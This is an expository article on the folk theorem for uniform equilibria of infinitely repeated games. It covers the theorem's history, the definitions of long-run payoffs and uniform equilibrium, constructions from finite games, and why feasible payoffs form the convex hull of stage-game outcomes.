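# The folk theorem for uniform equilibria of infinitely repeated games

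## The repeated game and the origin of the theorem

The folk theorem is a result in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose consequences also depend on what others decide. It concerns players who face the same game repeatedly. When they are patient and see each other's past actions, the average payoffs they can reach in equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that give every player at least a punishment level, which is roughly the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who defends himself as well as he can. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), describes the theory of repeated games as the benchmark for studying cooperation among agents with partly conflicting interests, such as firms in a market or farmers who share a pasture.

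### The stage game

The players repeat a stage game, which has n players, each with a finite set of actions A_i. They choose their actions simultaneously. An outcome, or action profile, consists of one action from each player. The payoff function g_i assigns each outcome a number, which player i wants to be as large as possible. *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011) starts from this set-up and illustrates it with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

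| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |
| **Player 1: D** | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |

The numbers are utilities, so they already account for everything a player cares about. If they were sums of money, a player with some concern for the other might prefer to cooperate, and then there would be no dilemma.

Players may also randomise. A mixed action is a probability distribution over one player's actions, and each player draws independently of the others. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Weighting the payoffs in the four cells by their probabilities gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 + 3q − p and player 2 an expected payoff of 1 + 3p − q. So in this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one unit and raises the other player's by three.

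A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixed action for each player such that no player can gain by changing only his own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. The dilemma has only one, because player 1's payoff falls as p rises, whatever q is, so his best p is zero, and the same holds for player 2. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

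### Histories and strategies

Suppose the same two people play the dilemma again every day, without end. Game theorists call this larger game a repeated game or supergame. In each round the players choose simultaneously, and the outcome then becomes public. The available actions and the payoffs stay the same from round to round, and every player knows everyone's payoffs in the stage game.

A history is the record of all outcomes so far. It is empty before the first round, and after t rounds of the dilemma there are 4^t possible histories. A strategy for player i is a rule that assigns a mixed action to every history, including those that the strategy itself would never produce. For three rounds of the dilemma, a strategy must cover 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, so even without randomising there are 2^21 strategies, about two million. Over an infinite horizon most strategies have no short description,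 but the ones that matter for the theorem do. One example is to cooperate in the first round, keep cooperating as long as nobody has ever defected, and defect forever once somebody has.

A player could also randomise by drawing a complete deterministic plan by lottery before the first round and then following it. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that, for players who remember the whole past, this is equivalent to randomising separately after each history, so Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, uses only rules that assign a mixed action to each history.

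Under perfect monitoring, every player learns after each round which actions the others took, but not the probabilities with which they chose them. If player 1 was supposed to toss a fair coin to choose between C and D, and plays D, player 2 cannot tell whether he tossed the coin or preferred to defect. But if the players are supposed to follow a fixed sequence of actions, everyone sees a deviation in the round in which it happens.

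A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is again a strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing only his own. Payoffs are long-run averages of the stage payoffs, and the uniform equilibrium is the version of equilibrium that suits them best. It is a strategy profile that remains an approximate equilibrium in every sufficiently long finite repetition. Some equilibria of the repeated game repeat an equilibrium of the stage game. If both players defect in every round regardless of the past, neither can gain by deviating, and they get (1, 1) forever. Repetition also makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, since both players can adopt the earlier rule of cooperating until somebody defects. A defector then gains one extra unit once and gets at most 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

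### What the theorem states

The folk theorem generalises this from the prisoner's dilemma to every finite stage game, and from one cooperative outcome to all equilibrium payoffs. By the theorem, a payoff vector is an equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game if and only if it is feasible and individually rational in the stage game.

A payoff vector is feasible if the players can obtain it as a long-run average by playing some sequence of outcomes. In the dilemma, (2, 2) is feasible because the players can alternate between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The vector (4, 4) is not feasible because no outcome gives the players a total of more than 6.

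Individual rationality means that each player i gets at least his min-max level v_i, the lowest payoff the others can hold him to by mixing independently when he plays a best reply. In the dilemma, v_i is 1 for both players, because the other player can do the most harm by defecting, and the best reply to that is to defect as well. The vector (0, 4) is feasible but not individually rational, since it gives player 1 less than he can secure alone. The vectors (3, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1) and a continuum of others meet both conditions.

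Both conditions refer only to the stage game. One can therefore find the possible equilibrium outcomes of the infinitely repeated game without examining any of its strategies, which is much of the theorem's appeal. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Robert Aumann (2005), the mathematician who named the theorem, calls an outcome "cooperative" if no player can guarantee himself anything better. Players can reach such outcomes by signing an agreement if courts will enforce it. Aumann points out that, by the theorem, repetition can also enforce such agreements without courts, because players can use later rounds to punish whoever breaks them.

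### A result without an author

Game theorists took an interest in repetition almost as soon as they had the concept of equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues early in 1950 to play a game with the dilemma's payoff structure 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The name seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*.

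The idea behind the folk theorem was also known by then. Thomas Schelling, an economist who later shared the Nobel prize with Aumann, wrote in 1956 that many agreements hold only because the parties expect future opportunities "whose value outweighs the momentary gain from cheating". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks that game theory was not yet developed enough for Schelling to state this precisely or prove it. The Academy also cites Luce and Raiffa's book for the conjecture that rational players should be able to cooperate if the game goes on long enough.

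Luce and Raiffa's conjecture about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is much narrower than the folk theorem, which describes all equilibrium payoffs in all games. In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2005), Aumann credits them with being the first to consider repeated games of this kind explicitly, but agrees with Hart that they did not have the theorem. He says that Martin Shubik's *Strategy and Market Structure* (1959) has a special case of the theorem, and that its proof contains the germ of the general one.

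Aumann's first paper in game theory proper, "Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games", appeared in the same year. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, credits it with the first formal definition of the repeated game, including the strategies, the probabilities they induce over infinite sequences of outcomes, and the resulting payoffs. However, Aumann proved a different theorem there, about strong equilibria, which are strategy profiles from which no group of players can deviate together so that all its members gain. Their payoffs correspond to the β-core of the stage game, the set of payoffs on which no group can improve for all its members when the remaining players do their best to stop it.

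The dilemma shows how the two results differ. The payoff (2, 2) is feasible and individually rational, so some Nash equilibrium yields it. No strong equilibrium does, because the two players could jointly switch to cooperating and get 3 each. The 1959 theorem therefore covers only some of the payoffs that the folk theorem covers, and in some games it covers none, since strong equilibria need not exist. However, Neyman writes in *Aumann Awarded Nobel Prize* (2006) that applying the theorem's method to single deviators instead of groups gives essentially the folk theorem. This is presumably why the Academy credits Aumann with the precise and general statement that later work built on.

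Aumann explains that nobody wrote the easier theorem down because people in those years published only a small part of what they knew and preferred mathematically deep results, and the folk theorem is not deep. In the interview he says that he knew it in the late fifties "but was too young to recognize its importance", and that he wanted something harder. He now considers the easy theorem the more important of the two. He also suspects that others knew it, since anyone with mathematical training who thinks about repeated games for a little while will discover it.

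Another reason to want more than the folk theorem was that the set of all feasible and individually rational outcomes is, in Aumann's later words, "relatively vague and uninformative" as a solution (quoted in Hart and Neyman, *Game and Economic Theory*, 1995). The β-core, where it exists, is much narrower.

The name comes from a survey of repeated games that Aumann published in 1981. He wrote that the profession had known the result for at least fifteen or twenty years, that nobody had published it, and that "its authorship is obscure". He named the theorem after folk songs, which also have no known composer. According to a note to a later version of the survey, Aumann's *Repeated Games* (1985), the text comes from a one-day workshop on 10 August 1978 and mostly represents the state of the art in that year. The fifteen or twenty years should therefore be counted from 1978 rather than 1981.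 This gives a date between 1958 and 1963, which agrees with Aumann's recollection that the theorem was "in the air in the late fifties and early sixties".

### The version with authors

By the time of the workshop there was a stronger theorem, and its authorship is clear. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player gains by departing from the plan. The other players may not want to carry out the punishments they have threatened, since punishing can lower their own payoffs. Reinhard Selten had proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those in which someone has deviated. Such a demanding condition could have eliminated many of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

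When players are patient, requiring subgame perfection eliminates none of the equilibrium payoffs. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1976, in a mimeographed paper at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Ariel Rubinstein independently reached the same conclusion in "Equilibrium in Supergames", a research memorandum of that university which the literature dates to 1976 or 1977. In such constructions, players punish a deviator for a limited time only, and they also punish anyone who fails to punish. Both texts circulated for years before they were published in this form in 1994, so the same theorem is cited under dates almost two decades apart.

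In *Long-term competition*, Aumann and Shapley (1994) study the behaviour of nations "in a long-term context of continuing international rivalry", and they write for potential users of such analyses as well as fellow theorists. The subject fits Aumann's earlier work. In the 1960s he had worked on a project for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency about the Geneva negotiations with the Soviet Union, and he and his colleague Michael Maschler were struck that the same negotiations kept recurring.

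Aumann and Shapley regard the rules of such a rivalry as the easier part to model, because the possible actions and their consequences keep the same underlying structure over time, even if parameters vary and balances shift. The hard part is choosing a solution concept, the criterion for which behaviour counts as stable when every party can react to what the others have done. They observe that game theorists have always been more comfortable with static models than with dynamic ones, and that any prediction will probably be very sensitive to this choice. They go on to examine subgame perfection. The theorem assumes more regularity than their description of world politics, since in a repeated game the same actions lead to the same payoffs in every round.

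Later writers have not always distinguished the folk theorem for Nash equilibria from the one for subgame-perfect equilibria. Renault and Tomala remark in a footnote to their introduction that the folk theorem is generally attributed to Aumann and Shapley and to Rubinstein, but when they prove the Nash version, they call its origin difficult to establish and quote Aumann on its obscurity. The second description is the accurate one. Sorin's handbook chapter correctly distinguishes the two theorems. It calls the theorem on Nash equilibria only the "Folk theorem" and attaches the names of Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein to the theorem on subgame-perfect equilibria.

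## How long-run payoffs are measured and what makes an equilibrium uniform

When the dilemma is repeated forever, each player gets an infinite sequence of payoffs x_1, x_2, x_3, and so on. Whether a player gains by deviating depends on how the player compares these sequences. Game theorists have several methods for this, which give the same result for most sequences but not all.

### Finite and discounted averages

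If the game lasts T rounds, the natural measure is the T-round average:

x̄_T = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T) / T

If the players randomise, one takes its expected value. Every round up to T counts equally, and later rounds do not count at all. The discounted average instead gives some weight to every round, but each round has only δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is at least 0 and less than 1:

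(1 − δ)(x_1 + δx_2 + δ²x_3 + …)

The factor 1 − δ makes the weights sum to 1, so a player who gets 3 in every round has an average of 3 by either measure. With δ = 0.99, the first 69 rounds account for half the weight. Renault and Tomala also interpret 1 − δ as the probability that the game ends after the current round. On that interpretation, a game with δ = 0.99 lasts 100 rounds on average.

In both cases only finitely many rounds have a noticeable effect on the average. One can describe very patient players by letting T grow without limit or letting δ approach 1.

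### Sequences without a limit

The limit of the T-round averages cannot always measure the payoff in an infinite game, because it may not exist. Suppose a player gets 0 in the first round, 1 in the next two, 0 in the next four, 1 in the next eight, and so on. Each block is one round longer than all the earlier blocks together, so even late blocks move the average substantially. After 3, 15 and 63 rounds the average is 2/3. After 7, 31 and 127 rounds it is 2/7, 10/31 and 42/127, which approaches 1/3. The average therefore swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Discounting makes the swings smaller but does not remove them. As δ approaches 1, the discounted average of this sequence keeps moving between about 0.497 and 0.503.

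One could exclude plans with this defect, but deviations are harder to exclude. Even if the agreed plan gives the same payoffs in every round, a deviator may produce a sequence like this one by switching between two actions in ever longer blocks. A theory of equilibrium therefore needs a way to determine whether he gains by doing so.

One solution is to use the lower limit, which is the lowest level to which the averages keep returning, here 1/3. Another is the upper limit, the highest such level, here 2/3. Neither is additive. If two players share one unit in every round and player 1 gets the block sequence, player 2 gets its mirror image. Each player then has 1/3 by the lower limit and 2/3 by the upper limit, although their payoffs add up to 1 in every round.

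A Banach limit avoids this problem. It is a rule that assigns a number to every bounded sequence, is linear, agrees with the ordinary limit where there is one, and gives the same value when the first term is dropped. Applied to the two players' averages, it yields numbers that sum to 1. But there are infinitely many Banach limits, and they give the block sequence different values between 1/3 and 2/3. The proof that Banach limits exist relies on a form of the axiom of choice and does not construct an example.

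The overtaking criterion compares running totals of payoffs instead of averages. One payoff sequence overtakes another if, from some round on, its total is ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. Some pairs of sequences are unranked because neither total stays ahead.

To see how the criteria differ, suppose a player gets 1/2 in every round if he follows the plan. One deviation would give him the block sequence, and another would give him 1 in one round and 1/2 in all the others.

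| Criterion | Is the block sequence a gain? | Is a single extra 1/2 a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | No | No |
| Upper limit | Yes | No |
| Banach limit | Depends on the Banach limit | No |
| Overtaking | No | Yes |

A one-time gain, or a loss from punishing someone for a limited number of rounds, does not affect a player's payoff under the three criteria that use averages, but it does under overtaking.

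Sorin defines two equilibrium concepts using the lower and upper limits of average payoffs. Both require the average payoffs to converge when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. In a lower equilibrium, no player can deviate and get a lower limit above his equilibrium payoff. In an upper equilibrium, no player can deviate and get an upper limit above it, which is a stricter condition.

With randomisation, it also matters whether one takes the expectation or the limit first. Suppose a fair coin decides before the first round whether a player gets the block sequence or its mirror image. His expected payoff is 1/2 in every round, so the lower limit of his expected average payoffs is 1/2. But the lower limit of his realised average payoffs is 1/3 whichever way the coin falls.

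The choice among the criteria based on averages does not matter much for the folk theorem, because the punishment in Sorin's proof holds even the upper limit of a deviator's averages to his min-max level with probability one. The more serious weakness is that limits don't determine payoffs over any particular finite horizon, so a deviation may gain nothing in the limit and still be very profitable for a million rounds.

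### The definition of uniform equilibrium

Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, distinguishes two approaches to long-run payoffs. In the undiscounted approach, one picks a criterion such as the lower limit and optimises it. In the uniform approach, one looks for strategies that do nearly as well as possible in every sufficiently long finite game.

Let γ_i(T, σ) be player i's expected T-round average if everyone follows the strategy profile σ. If player i switches to another strategy τ_i while the others keep to σ, write his average as γ_i(T, τ_i, σ_−i). The profile σ is a uniform equilibrium if it satisfies two conditions:

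- **Convergence:** for every player i, γ_i(T, σ) converges as T grows. The vector of these limits is the uniform equilibrium payoff.
- **No large gains:** for every ε > 0 there is a horizon T_0 such that, for every T ≥ T_0, every player i and every strategy τ_i,

γ_i(T, τ_i, σ_−i) ≤ γ_i(T, σ) + ε.

In the condition on gains, T_0 may depend on ε, since a stricter tolerance may require a longer game, but the same T_0 must work for all deviations.

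Cooperating in the dilemma until somebody defects, and defecting forever afterwards, passes this test. In a game of T rounds, a deviator does best to defect in the last round. This raises his total by 1 and his average by 1/T, so T_0 = 1/ε is long enough. For a tolerance of 0.01, that is 100 rounds.

Now suppose that the players are slow to react. Both cooperate, but if one of them first defects in round n, the other keeps cooperating through round n² and then defects forever. No deviation is profitable in the limit, because every deviator eventually gets at most 1 per round, so his average falls towards 1 or below. The profile is therefore an upper equilibrium. But a player who starts to defect in round 1000 gets 4 in every round up to round 1,000,000, which brings his average at that point to about 3.999 instead of 3. By starting later, he can make a similar gain at a later horizon. Every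 deviation stops being profitable after some horizon, but no single horizon works for all deviations, so the profile is not a uniform equilibrium.

Every uniform equilibrium is an upper equilibrium and hence also a lower one. For every ε > 0, a deviator's average exceeds the equilibrium average by at most ε at all horizons beyond some T_0, so the upper limit of the deviator's average exceeds the equilibrium payoff by at most ε. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, treats uniform equilibrium as the standard concept for undiscounted repeated games but calls the condition on gains a strong requirement.

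### How to build one from finite games

The definition asks for one profile that works for every ε at once, which makes it awkward to check directly. Renault and Tomala recall a lemma by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir that makes this easier. According to the lemma, a payoff vector x is a uniform equilibrium payoff if and only if it satisfies either of two conditions, which are equivalent to each other:

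- **The long-horizon condition:** for every ε > 0 there are a profile σ and a horizon T_0 such that, in every game of T ≥ T_0 rounds, each player i gets at least x_i − ε if everyone follows σ and at most x_i + ε if he deviates.
- **The finite-game condition:** there are tolerances ε_k that decrease to 0, horizons T_k and profiles σ_k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that σ_k is an ε_k-equilibrium of the T_k-round game and its payoff is within ε_k of x.

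Both conditions allow a different profile for each tolerance. The finite-game condition looks especially weak because it constrains σ_k only at horizon T_k. The profile might fail to meet it if the game lasted one more round.

A uniform equilibrium satisfies both conditions. For any ε, its averages are eventually within ε/2 of x and no deviation gains more than ε/2, which gives the long-horizon condition. The finite-game condition follows by applying the long-horizon condition with tolerance ε_k/2 and choosing one of the horizons it covers. Player i then gets at least x_i − ε_k/2 without deviating and at most x_i + ε_k/2 by deviating, so the gain is at most ε_k.

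The converse needs a construction, since one has to turn infinitely many profiles into one. The players follow σ_1 for T_1 rounds, then forget everything that has happened and start σ_1 again, and so on for l_1 cycles. They then switch to l_2 cycles of σ_2, each of T_2 rounds, then to l_3 cycles of σ_3, and continue in this way forever. The numbers of cycles have to satisfy

l_k T_k ε_k ≥ T_(k+1).

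The players keep playing σ_k for so long that one cycle of σ_(k+1) is short in comparison. For example, if T_k = 10^k and ε_k = 1/k, then 10k cycles of σ_k are enough.

Suppose player i deviates from this combined plan and the game stops at an arbitrary round T. In each completed cycle of σ_j, he gets on average at most x_i + 2ε_j, because the payoff of σ_j is at most x_i + ε_j and deviating adds at most ε_j. This holds whatever happened earlier, since the other players' strategies ignore play from before the cycle. The bound may fail in the cycle in progress at round T, because σ_k is an approximate equilibrium only over its full length, and a player may gain a lot if the game stops in the middle. But by the choice of l_(k−1), a cycle of σ_k takes up at most a fraction ε_(k−1) of the rounds played so far, and payoffs are bounded, so this gain hardly affects the average. The effect of the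 early cycles with large tolerances also fades as T grows, since there are only finitely many of them.

The deviator's average can therefore exceed x_i only by an amount that vanishes as T grows, and the bound is the same for all deviations. Similar bounds show that the average of a player who does not deviate converges to x_i. The combined plan is thus a uniform equilibrium with payoff x.

By the lemma, the payoff of an exact equilibrium of any finite repetition is also a uniform equilibrium payoff, because the players can repeat that equilibrium in cycles forever. The finite-game condition also shows that the set of uniform equilibrium payoffs is closed. Suppose that x is the limit of uniform equilibrium payoffs. For each k, choose one of them within 1/(2k) of x, and then a finite game with a 1/(2k)-equilibrium whose payoff is within 1/(2k) of that one. These profiles are 1/k-equilibria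 with payoffs within 1/k of x, so x satisfies the condition too. Since stage payoffs are bounded, the set is compact.

The set of uniform equilibrium payoffs is also convex. Given two uniform equilibria, the players can follow one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, basing their play in each round only on past rounds of the same kind. A deviator can gain at most a small amount in each kind of round, so this is again a uniform equilibrium, and its payoff is the midpoint of the original two. In the dilemma, alternating between the rule that sustains (3, 3) and permanent defection gives (2, 2). Repeating this step gives all mixtures whose weights are fractions with a power of 2 as the denominator, such as 1/4 or 3/8, and because the set is closed, it contains all other mixtures too.

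The sets of exact equilibrium payoffs for a fixed T or δ are also compact, but Sorin points out that they need not be connected. For example, suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Played once, this game has three equilibria, in which each player gets 2, 1 or 2/3.

### From finite averages to discounted ones

The definition of uniform equilibrium mentions only finite games. Nevertheless, a uniform equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium of the discounted game for every δ close enough to 1. The proof by Renault and Tomala uses an identity that expresses the discounted average as a weighted mean of all the finite averages:

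The discounted payoff is a weighted average of the average payoffs over the first T stages, for T = 1, 2, 3, and so on. If x_t is the payoff in stage t and x̄_T is the average of x_1 through x_T, then (1 − δ)(x_1 + δx_2 + δ²x_3 + …) = w_1 x̄_1 + w_2 x̄_2 + w_3 x̄_3 + …, where δ is the discount factor and w_T = T(1 − δ)²δ^(T−1).

To derive it, we write the factor δ^(t−1) that multiplies each x_t as the sum (1 − δ)(δ^(t−1) + δ^t + δ^(t+1) + …). Then x_t appears once for every horizon T ≥ t, with the coefficient (1 − δ)²δ^(T−1). Adding the terms with the same T gives (1 − δ)²δ^(T−1)(x_1 + … + x_T), which is w_T x̄_T.

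The weights are positive, sum to 1, and are largest near T = 1/(1 − δ). As δ approaches 1, more of the weight falls on long horizons. With δ = 0.999, for example, all horizons below 100 together have less than half a percent of the weight.

Take a uniform equilibrium with payoff x, and let T_0 be a horizon beyond which no deviation yields player i an average above x_i + ε. Let M be the largest absolute value of any stage payoff. If δ is so close to 1 that the horizons below T_0 have total weight at most ε, player i's discounted average from deviating is at most x_i + ε + 2Mε. Without deviating, player i's discounted average converges to x_i as δ approaches 1, so the possible gain from deviating becomes arbitrarily small.

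The argument depends on T_0 being the same for all deviations. The slow reaction to defection described above fails in discounted games for the same reason as in finite ones. With δ = 0.9999, a player who first defects in round 1000 gets a discounted average of about 3.9, because the punishment starts only in round 1,000,000, when it has almost no weight.

The identity also explains why discounting dampened the swings of the block sequence, because a weighted mean of finite averages cannot vary more in the long run than the averages themselves. If the finite averages converge, the discounted averages converge to the same limit. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved the converse for bounded sequences, so a strategy profile has a long-run payoff under finite averaging exactly when it has one under discounting. However, Renault and Tomala note that some profiles are ε-equilibria for all δ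 close to 1 without being uniform equilibria.

A similar rearrangement works for any weights that sum to 1 and never increase from one round to the next. If round t has weight p_t, the average over the first T rounds gets weight T(p_T − p_(T+1)). Neyman calls such weightings impatient valuations and allows each player to have a different one. He shows that if a game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for every ε finitely many neighbourhoods cover all combinations of valuations, and within each neighbourhood a single strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium with nearly constant payoffs. The players can therefore slightly misjudge their own or each other's patience without much harm.

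### Unknown horizons and approximate optimality

This robustness is the main argument for uniform equilibrium. Sorin observes that players usually don't know the exact length of a finite game, or at least that it isn't common knowledge, and that a last round disturbs play in all earlier ones. The discounted game has no last round, but the players have to know the discount factor precisely. Exact equilibria may depend on the exact value of T or δ, whereas the same uniform equilibrium works for all sufficiently long games.

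Players in a uniform equilibrium optimise only approximately. At any given horizon, a player may have a deviation that strictly improves his average payoff, as long as the improvement tends to zero as the horizon grows. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires this leeway, because defecting in the last round always gains one unit. If the last round is known and players optimise exactly, (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff, however long the game is.

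A player must know which round is last to exploit the last-round defection, but the definition also tolerates some profitable deviations that don't require this knowledge. Suppose the players follow the usual rule of cooperating until somebody defects, except that they ignore defections in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and all other square numbers. A player can defect in exactly those rounds without knowing the horizon. In a million rounds he gains 1000 units, which raises his average by 0.001. Since the average gain shrinks like 1/√T, the profile is a uniform equilibrium, although his total gain grows without limit.

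Uniform equilibrium is not convincing as a prediction that players will forgo a small but certain gain, unless finding or carrying out the deviation takes more effort than the gain is worth. It is much more convincing as a description of which average payoffs patient players can sustain, because no player can raise their own average appreciably by deviating. It is also easier to work with. Renault and Tomala concentrate on uniform equilibria because the sharpest characterisations are available for them, while the limits of exact equilibrium payoffs are more technical.

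### Games in which the state changes

It is easy to show that a repeated game has a uniform equilibrium, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the stage game. This argument fails in stochastic games, where payoffs depend on the current state and the players' actions influence the next one. An action that is best today may lead to a bad state that the players can never leave. Playing approximate equilibria of finite games one after another does not work either, because the players can agree to ignore the past but cannot return the game to its initial state. Mertens and Neyman proved existence for two-player zero-sum stochastic games in 1981. Eilon Solan proved it in 1999 for three-player absorbing games, which have only one state that the players can leave, and Nicolas Vieille proved it in 2000 for all two-player stochastic games. In July 2026, Neyman still described existence for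 general finite stochastic games with three or more players as a foundational open problem.

Recent progress concerns special classes of games. In *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, Solan and Vieille (2025) study absorbing games with any number of players, who get nothing until the game ends and a positive payoff when it does. They call two action profiles connected if players can move from one to the other by changing one player's action at a time without ending the game. They prove that an undiscounted equilibrium exists if no connected set of such profiles is a product of sets of individual actions. Under this condition, each connected set contains a profile from which several players can end the game by changing their actions together, although no smaller subset of them could.

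In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (November 2026), Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz study a related class of games, in which each player decides when to stop and the payoffs depend on who stops first and when. They prove that every such game with three players and integrable payoffs has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. For more than three players, their proof also requires that the information the players observe over time contain enough randomness to replace a public lottery, as it does if they watch a fair coin toss in every round. They do not know whether the result holds for more than three players without this condition. If the games had a finite horizon, backward induction would be enough to prove that an ε-equilibrium exists.

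## Why the feasible payoffs are the convex hull of the stage-game outcomes

Of the two conditions in the folk theorem, feasibility is the one that does not depend on the players' incentives. The feasible set F is the convex hull of the payoff vectors of the stage game's outcomes, meaning the set of all their weighted averages:

F = { Σ λ(a) g(a) : λ(a) ≥ 0 for every outcome a, and Σ λ(a) = 1 }

With two players, one can draw F by putting a pin at each payoff vector and stretching a rubber band around the pins. In the dilemma this gives a parallelogram with corners (1, 1), (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4). A vector (x, y) lies in it exactly when x + 3y and 3x + y are both between 4 and 12. The vector (3.5, 2) is not feasible because 3x + y is 12.5, although its total of 5.5 is below the 6 that mutual cooperation yields.

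### No strategy leaves the hull

Take any strategy profile, however complicated, and let f_T(a) be the expected share of the first T rounds in which the players produce outcome a. The expected average payoff is

Σ f_T(a) g(a).

The shares are nonnegative and sum to 1, so this is a point of F. For example, suppose each player tosses a fair coin to choose their first action and then always copies the other's previous action. If they start with the same action, they repeat it forever, and otherwise they swap actions every round. Each of the four outcomes then has probability 1/4 in every round, so the expected payoff is (2, 2).

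The same argument works for discounted payoffs if round t has weight (1 − δ)δ^(t−1) instead of 1/T. It also works for limits of averages, because the convex hull of finitely many points is closed. A public lottery cannot produce payoffs outside F either, since it only changes the weight on each stage-game outcome.

However, all players must evaluate the same shares, and the upper limit of average payoffs violates this condition. *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case in which two players take turns winning blocks of rounds, and the length of each block is the square of the one before. Both players' average payoffs have an upper limit of 1, although only one player wins each round. Uniform equilibrium rules out such paths because it requires the averages to converge.

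### Building the main path

Conversely, the players can reach every point of F by following a fixed sequence of outcomes, the main path. If the weights are fractions with a common denominator p, a cycle of p rounds is enough. For example, to put weight 2/3 on (C, C) and 1/3 on (D, C), the players repeat the cycle (C, C), (C, C), (D, C), which pays player 1 an average of (3 + 3 + 4)/3 = 10/3 and player 2 an average of (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. If the game stops in the middle of a cycle, the error is small. After 100 rounds the averages are 3.33 and 2.01.

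The order of play within the cycle affects the discounted average, which gives earlier rounds more weight, but not the long-run average. With δ = 0.9, the discounted average payoffs are about (3.30, 2.10) when player 1's best round, (D, C), comes last and about (3.37, 1.89) when it comes first. The difference disappears as δ approaches 1.

If the weights are irrational, no cycle can match them exactly. Sorin's handbook chapter therefore joins together cycles that approximate the weights more and more closely, much as one builds a uniform equilibrium from finite games. A single rule also works for all weights. In each round t, the players choose the outcome whose count so far is furthest below its quota of tλ_k rounds, where λ_k is the outcome's weight.

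Suppose m outcomes have positive weight. Just before the choice in round t, the quotas sum to t and the counts to t − 1, so the shortfalls sum to 1 and the largest is at least 1/m. Playing that outcome lowers its shortfall by 1, which leaves it above −1. The other shortfalls only grow, so every shortfall stays above −1. After each round the shortfalls sum to zero, so none can exceed m − 1. The share of each outcome therefore differs from its weight by less than m/t, which tends to zero.

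For example, let (C, C) have weight 1/√2, or about 0.707, and let (D, C) have the rest. The resulting sequence never settles into a cycle. In the first ten rounds, the rule selects (D, C) in rounds 2, 6 and 9, and (C, C) in the others. The average payoffs after these rounds are (3.3, 2.1), close to the target of about (3.293, 2.121).

Mathematicians know this as the chairman assignment problem, in which a union of states chooses a chairman every year so that each state's number of chairmen stays proportional to its weight. *Primitive periods in greedy chip-firing games* (2026) reports that under the rule of choosing the largest shortfall, the largest possible gap between count and quota for m outcomes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 5/6 of a round for three outcomes. No rule that chooses without knowing the future target shares can guarantee a smaller gap. *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's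 solution of the chairman assignment problem* (2024) recounts a slightly better result for fixed weights, Robert Tijdeman's 1980 algorithm, which keeps every count within 1 − 1/(2m − 2) of its quota, or 3/4 for three outcomes. Any bounded gap is good enough for long-run averages, so the players can use the simpler largest-shortfall rule.

The main path never needs more than n + 1 different outcomes, where n is the number of players, by Carathéodory's theorem. If three players have ten actions each, for example, the path needs at most four of the 1000 outcomes. When a point is a weighted average of more than n + 1 payoff vectors, one can shift weight among them without moving the point until one weight reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most n + 1 vectors. In the dilemma, equal weights on all four outcomes give (2, 2). The payoffs of (C, C) and (D, D) add up to (4, 4), and so do those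 of (C, D) and (D, C), so the players can move all the weight from the first pair to the second and alternate between (C, D) and (D, C).

### What repetition adds

In the dilemma, the players can reach every point of F in a single round, because their expected payoffs from mixing independently cover the whole parallelogram as their probabilities of cooperating range from 0 to 1. For instance, their expected payoffs are (10/3, 2) if player 2 cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability 2/3.

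This is a special feature of the dilemma's payoffs. In the following game the players want to coordinate but disagree about where.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If player 1 plays top with probability p and player 2 independently plays left with probability q, their expected payoffs are pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). These are equal only when p + q = 1, and then each player gets p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Independent mixing reaches exactly the vectors in the triangle with √x + √y ≤ 1, which cover only a third of its area. Payoffs are lower under independent mixing because the players often end up at top and right, or bottom and left, where both get nothing.

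The players can play top and left in the first round and bottom and right in the second. This wastes no round and gives each player an average payoff of 1/2. Repetition thus lets them correlate their actions using the round number, which both know.

### Taking turns and public lotteries

A public lottery would also do this. If both players see a fair coin toss before each round, they can play top and left after heads and bottom and right after tails, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/2. Many papers on repeated games assume such a device because it makes all of F available in every round. But the players may not have a device that can produce all the probabilities they need, an objection Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) raise in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*.

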